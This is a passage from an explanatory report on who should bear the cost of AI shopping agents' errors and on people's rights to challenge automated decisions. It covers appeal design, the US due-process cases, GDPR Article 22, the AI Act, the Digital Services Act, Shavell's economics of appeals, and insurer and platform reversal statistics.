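The main argument for making the agent's provider pay for mistaken purchases is that it can do the most to prevent them. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, at an average cost of $40. The total loss is $200,000 a month, but users lose an average of 20 cents per purchase, so few will complain or switch to another agent. If a $50,000 improvement would halve the errors, a provider that bears the losses would save $100,000 in the first month. Without that liability, its only reason to make the improvement would be to protect its reputation. The provider also has the records to find and repay everyone affected by the same fault.

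Making providers pay for everything would encourage users to give careless instructions, or to call a purchase an error when they had only changed their minds. Providers might then ask users to confirm every purchase, which would bring back approval fatigue.

Merchants have a strong claim to keep the money when they have sent what the agent ordered. They usually can't see the user's instructions, and they may have already paid for packing and delivery. Goodwin points out that large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to agent platforms, while small ones often lack the bargaining power. A merchant's claim is weaker if it should have noticed the mistake. It should query an order for 400 kettles to a private flat, much as Revlon's lenders should have queried an unexpected early repayment from an insolvent company. The lenders also had little basis for saying they had relied on the payment,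 since six of the ten managers learned of the extra money only when Citibank asked for it back.

Consumers can choose an agent, set a budget and check an order, so it is reasonable for them to bear some losses, but they can't inspect the model or foresee every mistake it might make. Chargeflow reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked US regulators to ensure that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

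These arguments support making the provider pay when its agent breaks a clear instruction or fills a gap in a way no sensible shopper would, as with the one-hour connection. The user should bear the cost when the agent makes a reasonable choice they dislike, after using any right to return the item. The merchant should pay if it misdescribed the product or ignored an obvious mistake. Visa's rule is harder to defend when an agent breaks an instruction, because it makes the cardholder responsible for errors that only the provider can fix. Visa can remove a provider from its programme, but that threat is unlikely to make a provider reduce a modest, steady error rate.

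Deciding which party was at fault costs money, and a $40 filter isn't worth two years in court. For small purchases, it may be cheaper to refund the user automatically from a common fund, which is in effect what American Express plans to do. Providers would still have a reason to improve their agents if their contributions to the fund rose with their agents' error rates.

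## The right to challenge a decision

A shopper who receives the wrong filter can dispute the charge with a bank, but a family whose benefit has stopped can only appeal to the benefits office or to somebody above it.

Appeals bring in information that the earlier safeguards lack. When the benefits program miscalculates the income of a claimant who is paid every four weeks and refuses her claim, the refusal looks ordinary to a clerk, but she knows what she earns. Her knowledge helps only if she learns of the decision, can find the mistake and can reach someone able to correct it.

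### The parts of an appeal

Suppose a claimant earns $900 every four weeks, which comes to $975 a month. The program wrongly treats the $900 as fortnightly pay, calculates her income as $1,950 a month and refuses her claim because the limit is $1,500.

A person needs to know about a decision before she can challenge it. A letter may go to an old address, and some decisions come with no letter. A job applicant screened out by software may never hear back, and a social media user may not know that a platform is showing her posts to fewer people.

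The notice should give specific reasons. If an applicant whose income is under the limit receives a letter that reads only "income too high", she may assume that she misunderstood the limit. If it reads "Your monthly income of $1,950 is above the limit of $1,500", she can see at once that the income figure is wrong.

To prove it, she needs to see the evidence, here the pay records the program used and how it converted them into a monthly figure. An office may withhold these as a supplier's trade secret, or may not have kept them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that an explanation alone is not enough to contest a decision, and asks whether European law gives people a right to evidence as well.

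A time limit on appeals lets an office treat old cases as closed, but it can shut out people with good cases. If a person has 14 days to appeal and must include proof of pay dates that their employer takes three weeks to confirm, they will miss the deadline through no fault of their own. The office can reduce this problem by starting the time limit only when the person has received proper reasons for the decision, and by letting them lodge the appeal first and send the proof later.

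The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is unclear. Australia's Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to disprove the debts it had calculated, and many had to look for payslips that were several years old. It is fairer to put the burden on the office when it holds the better records or claims that something has changed.

The reviewer has to be independent of the original decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an official who reviews a welfare case may have dealt with it before, but must not have taken part in the decision under review. That rule is not enough for automated decisions, because a reviewer new to the case can still enter the same pay records into the same program and get $1,950 again. The reviewer has to work out the income separately, preferably before seeing the program's result.

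The reviewer needs the power to replace a decision as well as cancel it. English courts that find an official decision unlawful usually cancel it and send the case back to the body that made it. If a benefits office then runs the claim through the same uncorrected program, the claimant will be refused again even though she won her case. A reviewer who can grant the claim and order back payments prevents this.

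Because a failure at any point can sink the appeal, small weaknesses add up. If each of these seven parts works for 90% of claimants, and the failures are independent, the share of people with a good case who get through all seven is:

0.9^7 ≈ 48%

Even a claimant who gets through may have no money while she waits. That depends on an eighth part of the right to challenge a decision, which is how a pending appeal affects the decision.

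### Whether the decision waits

An appeal has suspensive effect if it puts the challenged decision on hold until the appeal is settled. A family already receiving benefits, for example, continues to receive payments during the appeal. In two cases, the Supreme Court considered when the US Constitution requires suspensive effect, and it reached opposite results.

In *Goldberg*, New York City had stopped welfare payments to people it believed no longer qualified. They got seven days' notice and could object in writing, but a full hearing came only after the money had stopped. The Court ruled 5–3 that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on and would struggle to fight a legal case while looking for food and rent money. Recipients were entitled to present their case in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the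 city did not have to provide one.

Justice Black, who dissented, warned that the ruling could hurt the people it was meant to help. If officials could not stop payments quickly, he argued, they would investigate applicants for longer before paying them. Applicants get no money during the investigation, so some of the poorest people would go without it for longer.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court ruled six to two that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. He had already had the chance to see his file and respond in writing, and he could receive back pay if he won later. The Court gave two main reasons for treating him differently from the families in New York. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so recipients were less likely to be destitute without them. The decisions also relied largely on doctors'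 reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty.

The *Mathews* test, which American courts still use to decide how much process the Constitution requires, weighs three things:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

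The Court did not express this as a formula, but a simple inequality shows how the factors trade off. An extra safeguard is worth having if:

reduction in the risk of error × harm from an error > cost of the safeguard per case

Suppose an office is wrong in 10% of cases when it stops a benefit, and a hearing beforehand would prevent half of these errors. The hearing costs $300 per case, including payments the office can't recover from people who lose their case. If a wrong decision costs a destitute family $8,000, perhaps because they lose their home, the expected benefit of the hearing is 0.05 × $8,000 = $400, so the office should hold it. For someone with other income who would lose only $1,000, the expected benefit is $50, so a later hearing with back pay is better.

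The result depends heavily on which people the court averages over. The *Mathews* majority considered disability recipients in general and accepted that a final decision could take more than a year. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge himself had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

Averages are even less suitable for errors that software repeats. If a program is wrong about 1% of destitute families and a hearing would prevent half of the errors, the expected benefit is only $40 per case, well below the $300 cost. But if the 1% are the families with four-weekly pay, the expected benefit for each of them is 0.5 × $8,000 = $4,000. An office can calculate this higher figure only once it has found the fault. It should then give these families a hearing first, even though hearings for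 everyone would fail the test.

Lawmakers can give people more protection than the Constitution requires. In 1983 Congress began letting people who appeal a finding that they are no longer disabled ask for their payments to continue until a judge has heard the case. They have to ask within ten days of receiving the notice, much less time than they have to appeal, and they may have to repay the money if they lose. This risk probably discourages some hopeless appeals, but it also deters people who have good cases but no savings.

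New claimants, who have no payments to continue, still need a provisional payment or a fast decision.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

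Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could apparently avoid it by having a person approve the computer's answer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts that the rule that preceded Article 22 had gone unused in practice, and that many scholars doubted the new one would be effective when so many decisions fell outside it.

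A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ because of negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it made no decisions, since it only sent information to lenders. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

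The EU's Court of Justice, or CJEU (2023), ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court in the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If a bank instead weighs a score among many other factors and often lends to people who score badly, the score probably does not play the "determining role" that the court described, and the ruling would not cover it.

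The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation that makes an automated decision without a lawful ground breaks the law even if the affected person never invokes the article.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that could have made that reading obsolete, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states then appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). As of December 2026, the GDPR part of the package is still going through the legislative process, and the existing Article 22 remains law. The consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

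### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. A dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract settled much of the question.

An Austrian operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, and so was no explanation for the refusal.

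An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went to court again, and a court-appointed expert said she should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor and the ranges that produced each value. To let her check that this information was true, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

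The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The agency had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not use them. A system's complexity did not excuse a failure to explain it. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's announcement of the ruling, the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

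The court suggested it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For the benefits claimant, it might read "You would have qualified if your monthly income had been $450 lower." This is true, but it does not tell her that the program used a monthly income of $1,950. The GDPR separately gives her the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about her, including that figure, so she should ask for both the explanation and the data.

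A company can no longer refuse outright to explain a decision on the grounds of trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would expose them, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access to information when that access would compromise a trade secret.

CK's case also shows how slow such a right can be. More than five years passed between the first ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, which the court in Vienna then had to apply.

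### Newer European rights

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, even those that are not fully automated. A person can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring and public benefits. It gives no right to a new decision, so a person who wants to appeal must rely on another law.

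Formally, Article 86 already applies. The amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but according to EUR-Lex, the postponement for the listed uses covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text reproduced in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

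The right may have very little practical effect for another year. It exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats the later date as the one that matters. A claimant could argue that the annex already lists her kind of case, but that point is unsettled. The Act's exemption for systems already in use appears to limit this right as well.

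The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users of online platforms more complete rights. Suppose a platform removes a baker's video and suspends her account. Article 17 requires the platform to give her a statement of reasons that includes the facts it relied on, the law or term she supposedly broke, whether it used automated means, and how she can challenge the decision. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means.

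If she loses, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex cases. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform must pay the costs if she wins. But the body's decisions are not binding, so a platform can leave the video down and force her to go to court. Small platforms are generally exempt from the complaint and dispute rules.

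None of these articles requires the platform to restore the video while it considers the complaint. A delay of a few weeks may not matter if the baker's video shows an old recipe, but if it advertises a Christmas sale, getting it back in January will be of little use. However, if every complaint suspended the removal, people who post fraudulent advertisements could keep them online by appealing.

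### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, which let organisations make significant decisions by automated means on more legal grounds than before. Such decisions are still prohibited, with exceptions, when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

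The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The rules should therefore still apply when an employee merely clicks "confirm", though people will disagree about how much attention counts as meaningful.

The public guidance is partly out of date. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, confirms in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* that the Act's data protection provisions are in force. But the same page still says that an organisation needs a contract, legal authority or explicit consent for any solely automated decision of this kind. Someone relying on it could wrongly conclude that a decision was unlawful. Its practical advice is still useful, such as following up a spoken request in writing so that there is a record.

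According to the ICO, an organisation has one month to respond to a request not to be subject to an automated decision, and can take up to two more months if it needs them. Someone who has lost a housing payment could fall badly behind on the rent in three months. A dissatisfied person should complain to the organisation first, then to the regulator, and can also go to court.

### The United States

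The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. People who challenge government decisions rely on the Constitution, as in *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, or on the law governing a particular benefit. The Constitution's due process rules do not normally bind private companies.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance for federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum safeguards, including timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The guidance is not a statute, so a person who gets no appeal would probably need another legal basis to sue. It also doesn't cover state benefit offices, which administer many of the programs poor families depend on.

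Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Lawmakers had already delayed its start from February to June 2026, and it was being challenged in federal court, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

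California's privacy regulator finished its rules in September 2025, and businesses already using automated tools for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out of automated treatment. A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. This is a reasonable trade for a rejected tenant, who mainly wants the decision changed, but the appeal is useful only if the reviewer really reconsiders the case.

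Each of these laws has to specify how much of a decision a machine must make before the right applies. The table shows how they would treat a lender whose employee signs each refusal after glancing at the computer's recommendation.

| Law | Threshold | Is the borrower covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Based solely on automated processing | Probably, if the computer's score determines the result in practice |
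| UK law since the 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement | Yes, if a glance is not meaningful involvement |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| California | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, unless the employee understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |
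| Colorado | Materially influences the decision | Probably |

Thresholds based on influence are safer for the borrower. Under the other thresholds, a lender can argue that the law does not cover a decision because an employee reviewed it, and the borrower has no easy way to find out how long the employee spent on the review.

### The case for a right to contest

American proposals for regulating automated decisions have mostly favoured audits and impact assessments, which examine a whole system, over rights for individuals. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that individuals should also be able to challenge significant decisions, including those made by private companies. They rely on the general reasons for due process. A challenge can correct a mistake, let people take part in decisions about their own lives, and make it harder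 for those with power to use it arbitrarily.

Kaminski and Urban compare four existing laws to show how much a right to contest can vary. The laws differ in how closely they prescribe the procedure and in whether they state the grounds on which a challenge should succeed.

| Law | Procedure | Grounds for success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Largely left to the organisation | Not specified |
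| US copyright takedowns: a user can object when a platform removes material | The platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | Left to general copyright law, so the platform does not have to judge the dispute |
| US Fair Credit Billing Act: a cardholder can dispute a charge | The cardholder writes within 60 days, and the card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most | A list of billing errors |
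| EU "right to be forgotten": a person can ask a search engine to remove links about them | Largely left to the search engine | Information is outdated or irrelevant, for example, weighed against the public's interest in finding it |

A vague procedure can suit many kinds of decision, but it also lets an organisation design an appeal that few people can use. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* quotes Kaminski and Urban calling the Article 22 right "barely articulated". For a benefits office that makes similar decisions every day, the billing law is a better model. It has fixed deadlines and clear grounds, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which is a form of suspensive effect. Decisions about university admission or child custody would be harder to reduce to a list of errors.

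One objection is that a right to contest leaves the work of correcting errors to the people harmed by them. They have to notice the problem, collect documents and meet deadlines, often while short of money or ill. CK spent years in litigation over a €10 phone contract, when most people would have found another operator. An organisation can also point to its appeals process as proof of fairness while knowing that few people will use it.

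Defenders of individual rights can answer that appeals can work alongside supervision of the whole system. Under the CJEU's reading, Article 22 prohibits unlawful automated decisions even if nobody complains, and the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. Audits can also miss faults. An auditor who compares error rates by age and sex may never think to compare people by how often they are paid, while a single claimant with her payslips can reveal the fault. These are reasons to have both, but they do little for someone who can't face the paperwork. An office that relies on appeals should make them easy to start and pay for independent help.

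### Explanations that mislead

Even people who appeal may receive a misleading explanation. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, distinguishes models simple enough to follow from those that need a separate method to explain them afterwards. A decision tree for loans applies a fixed series of tests to details such as income and debt, so anyone can trace the path from an application to its refusal. For more complex models, researchers use methods such as LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to the result.

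These estimates only approximate what the model did. Douglas, a biomedical ethicist at Monash University, argues that they may be inaccurate or give people misplaced trust in a decision, so they are not reliable enough to identify or overturn unfair decisions. He would restrict fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret. He would also rule out automation where the decision depends on predicting someone's choices, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

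Supporters of complex models can reply that these models tend to be more accurate, as Douglas accepts, so a ban could make some decisions wrong that would otherwise have been right, even if it made them easier to explain. This argument has some force in credit scoring, where the lender wants to predict repayment, but little for benefits, where legislation sets the conditions and a program only has to apply them. The office can explain the four-weekly pay fault by showing each step of the calculation, without estimating what influenced a model.

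Counterfactual explanations avoid part of the problem because an office can test one by changing the claimant's income and running the program again. If the result changes, the explanation is accurate for that case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far such explanations help people contest decisions. It cites the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases the right to an explanation on informed self-advocacy, people's ability to stand up for their own interests.

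An accurate counterfactual explanation can still hide grounds for a challenge. Suppose a lender's model rejected an applicant but would have approved her if she had earned $5,000 more a year, or if she had lived in the next postcode. The lender could mention only the income and still be telling the truth. The applicant may then spend a year looking for a better-paid job, when she could have challenged the use of her postcode as unfair.

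*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses an example from credit scoring to argue that the law should ask for justification rather than explanation. An explanation describes how a system reached a result, while a justification gives the facts and rules that make the result right. "The model gave weight to your postcode" may be a perfect explanation, but it does not show that the lender was entitled to refuse the loan.

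A duty to justify would also make the explanation method less important. The benefits office would have to show that the claimant earned more than $1,500 a month, whatever its program had calculated, and she could prove otherwise with her payslips alone.

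## What appeals catch and what they miss

An appeal can correct a decision only if somebody brings one. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and investigates their complaints. The paper argues that Congress may rarely patrol because fire alarms take less effort, not because it is neglecting its job.

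A benefits office can find mistakes by waiting for claimants to appeal or by checking files at random. Waiting costs less, and claimants often know things that aren't in the file, but the office won't learn about mistakes that nobody reports.

### Why appeals can find errors cheaply

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Steven Shavell (1995) used a model to argue that appeals can be a better investment than improving first decisions. An office that improves its first decisions has to spend more on every case, while an appeals body spends money only on the cases people bring to it, and so makes use of what they know about the mistakes in their own cases.

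The model depends on wrongly treated people being more willing to appeal than others. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) expresses the condition with three quantities. R_c is what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, R_n is what they can expect to gain if it was right, and c is what the appeal costs them. Only the wrongly treated will appeal if:

R_c > c > R_n

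Suppose a refused claim is worth $2,000, and reviewers reverse 90% of wrong refusals and 5% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $1,800 on average to someone wrongly refused and $100 to someone rightly refused. If the cost of appealing isn't between these amounts, the office can change it so that appealing is worthwhile only for people who were wrongly refused.

| Cost of appealing | Who appeals | What would separate the groups |
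| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | Everyone refused | A fee of $100 |
| $150 | Only the wrongly refused | Nothing more |
| $2,500 | Nobody | A subsidy of $1,000 |

If the office wrongly refuses 100 people a day, then in the middle row it receives 100 appeals and corrects 90 errors. At $300 each, the reviews cost $30,000 a day. Spending an extra $5 on each of the 10,000 first decisions would cost $50,000.

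Real claimants differ more than this. Some don't know whether the decision was wrong. An office also can't set one fee that suits everybody, because a $100 fee that discourages a hopeless appeal from one person will stop a good appeal from another who has no savings. Shavell's original article discusses both complications, which weaken the result.

Edward Schwartz raised a different objection in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995). If only wrongly treated people appeal, a rational judge can reverse every decision without reading the file. Once people realise this, everyone will appeal, and an appeal will no longer indicate an error. Shavell replied that judges are supposed to decide on what happened at the trial, and that it would be improper to cite the appeal itself as a reason. That answer is reasonable for courts but less reassuring for an insurer's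 appeals desk, where a clerk who knows that most appeals succeed may approve the next one out of habit.

Appeals may also prevent errors. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell considers an official who wants to depart from the correct decision without provoking an appeal. If the correct payment is $1,000 and an appeal costs the claimant $150, the official can pay as little as $850. Cheaper appeals reduce how much the official can underpay. Random inspections can also discipline the official, but someone has to keep paying for them, whereas in the simplest version of the model the threat of an appeal is enough without anyone filing one.

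In the same model, appeals miss two kinds of error. When only the claimant can appeal, as with US Social Security benefits, nobody challenges a decision that is too generous. Claimants also don't challenge an error that costs them less than an appeal would. A program that underpaid 10,000 people by $100 each would cost them $1 million in total, but if an appeal cost $150, the office might never receive a complaint.

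### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and 10% of the people harmed appeal, as do 0.1% of everyone else. As before, reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong decisions they review and 5% of the right ones.

- Ten wrongly treated people appeal, and nine of them win.
- About ten of the other 9,900 people appeal, and on average half a person wins.

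Reviewers therefore reverse 9.5 of 19.9 decisions, or 48%. The office's true error rate is 1%, and 91 of the 100 errors still stand, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of both how often the office errs and how well appeals correct its errors.

In general, if e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a_w and a_r are the shares of wrong and right decisions that people appeal, and q and f are the shares of each that reviewers reverse:

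reversal rate = [e × a_w × q + (1 − e) × a_r × f] / [e × a_w + (1 − e) × a_r]

An office usually knows only the result of this calculation and the number of appeals. The table keeps q at 90% and f at 5% and varies the rest.

| Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Appeals among those harmed | Appeals among everyone else | Number of appeals | Reversal rate | Errors left standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
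| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 20 | 48% | 91 |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 109 | 13% | 91 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 48% | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.11% | 20 | 48% | 991 |

In the second row, more people with weak cases appeal, and the reversal rate falls to 13% although the office makes as many mistakes as in the first. The last row is more worrying because it has ten times as many errors as the first, but the office would see the same 20 appeals and the same 48% reversal rate. It could not tell from the appeals alone which situation it was in.

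A change in the reversal rate can still be a useful warning, as long as the same kinds of people keep appealing for the same reasons. If the rate jumps in the week after a new program starts, the office should find out why.

### Insurance denials

American health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans for older and disabled people, which often require a doctor to get approval before treatment. In 2024 insurers decided 52.8 million approval requests and refused 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, about 470,000, and insurers changed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals, about 380,000.

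The 380,000 changed decisions amount to 9% of all refusals. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the refusals, and the figures don't show how many of those were wrong. Not all of the changed decisions were clear mistakes either. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse it at the time, though the patient still had to wait.

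Appeal rates and outcomes also differ greatly between insurers. People appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals and 19.9% of CVS's. Kaiser changed 51% of the decisions that were appealed, and Centene changed 95.5%. Centene may make more mistakes, or it may ask for more paperwork at the start and reverse its refusals once the paperwork arrives.

Appeals are much rarer in the plans that individuals buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the decisions people appealed, although its counts work out to 63%. Based on those counts, appeals changed roughly one refusal in 900.

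The Medicare Advantage refusals came before treatment, when a doctor who wants to go ahead has a reason to appeal quickly. The marketplace refusals came after treatment, and insurers gave administrative reasons, such as duplicate or late claims, for 25% of them and medical necessity for only 5%. A clinic that corrects a refused claim can get paid without an appeal, and KFF's count of refusals leaves out claims resolved this way.

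KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers requests for approval in 2025 and finds that large insurers changed 67% of the refusals people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. These are the newest data, but federal rules required insurers to publish only percentages, not the number of requests or appeals behind them. The 67% is lower than the previous year's 80.7%, but it covers only the largest insurers and excludes urgent requests, so the difference doesn't establish that appeals succeeded less often.

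Automatic outside review may be one reason for the gap between the programs. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, while the other two programs have no such requirement. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal, which fits Shavell's idea of appeals as a threat.

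None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by people, so the 80.7% reversal rate is not evidence of how often an algorithm is wrong. Insurers increasingly use AI to process requests, and a median response time of about a day is consistent with that.

### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report what happens when users complain about their decisions. Kieran Maynard compiled the large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (2026). The platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of them (39.1%).

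| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The overall reversal rate would be 28% if Google had reversed none of the Search decisions whose outcomes are missing, and 56% if it had reversed all of them. In February 2026, the European Commission reported a lower cumulative rate, with platforms reversing 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed to them since the law took effect. This supports the general scale of Maynard's figure but doesn't confirm it, because the periods differ and both figures rely on platforms' own reports.

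TikTok's complaint figures can't be used to test the accuracy rate it reports for automated decisions, because they cover human decisions too. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the same half-year, 93.8% of them without human review, and reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions proved correct. That implies about 2.5 million wrong automated removals, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Users can also complain about suspended accounts and other restrictions outside the 112 million, and a platform may restore a post without counting the removal as a mistake.

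Users took only 14,989 disputes to independent dispute bodies in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision.

In the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of one dispute body's decisions went against the platform, some of them by default because the platform never sent the content for review. People who pursue a second appeal also probably have stronger cases than average.

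Platform appeals cover one kind of error that benefit appeals miss. Appeals Centre Europe also hears disputes about content a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Someone harassed by a post can therefore challenge the decision to keep it, but nobody has a similar interest in challenging a benefit wrongly granted to a stranger.

### Why people do not appeal

Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a dispute with their insurer to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew they had this right. Of insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

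Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why so few people appeal. In Medicare, 58% of people knew of the right to outside review, but patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals. Patients who didn't appeal may have accepted a different treatment, paid for the refused one themselves, been too ill to fight, or agreed with the insurer. The survey recorded only what people believed and did, so it can't show how many more would appeal if they knew their rights.

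A badly designed appeal can also seem pointless. EUbusiness reports that, in the European Commission's preliminary view, Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain themselves or add evidence when they appealed. A user who knew that a removed photograph showed a museum statue would have no way to tell the reviewer.

Platforms can also suspend people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. In Shavell's terms, the risk of suspension adds to the cost of an appeal. It will deter some people from filing junk complaints, but it will also deter people with good cases who can't predict how the platform will judge them. YouTube's low reversal rate might mean that it makes fewer mistakes, that it receives more junk complaints, or that its reviewers are harder to persuade.

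People who don't appeal are unlikely to be a random group. If those with less time, money or confidence appeal less often, appeals will correct a smaller share of the errors made against them. An office that then adjusts its program using only the appeals it received will fix the problems of the claimants most likely to appeal.

### When disputes reach court

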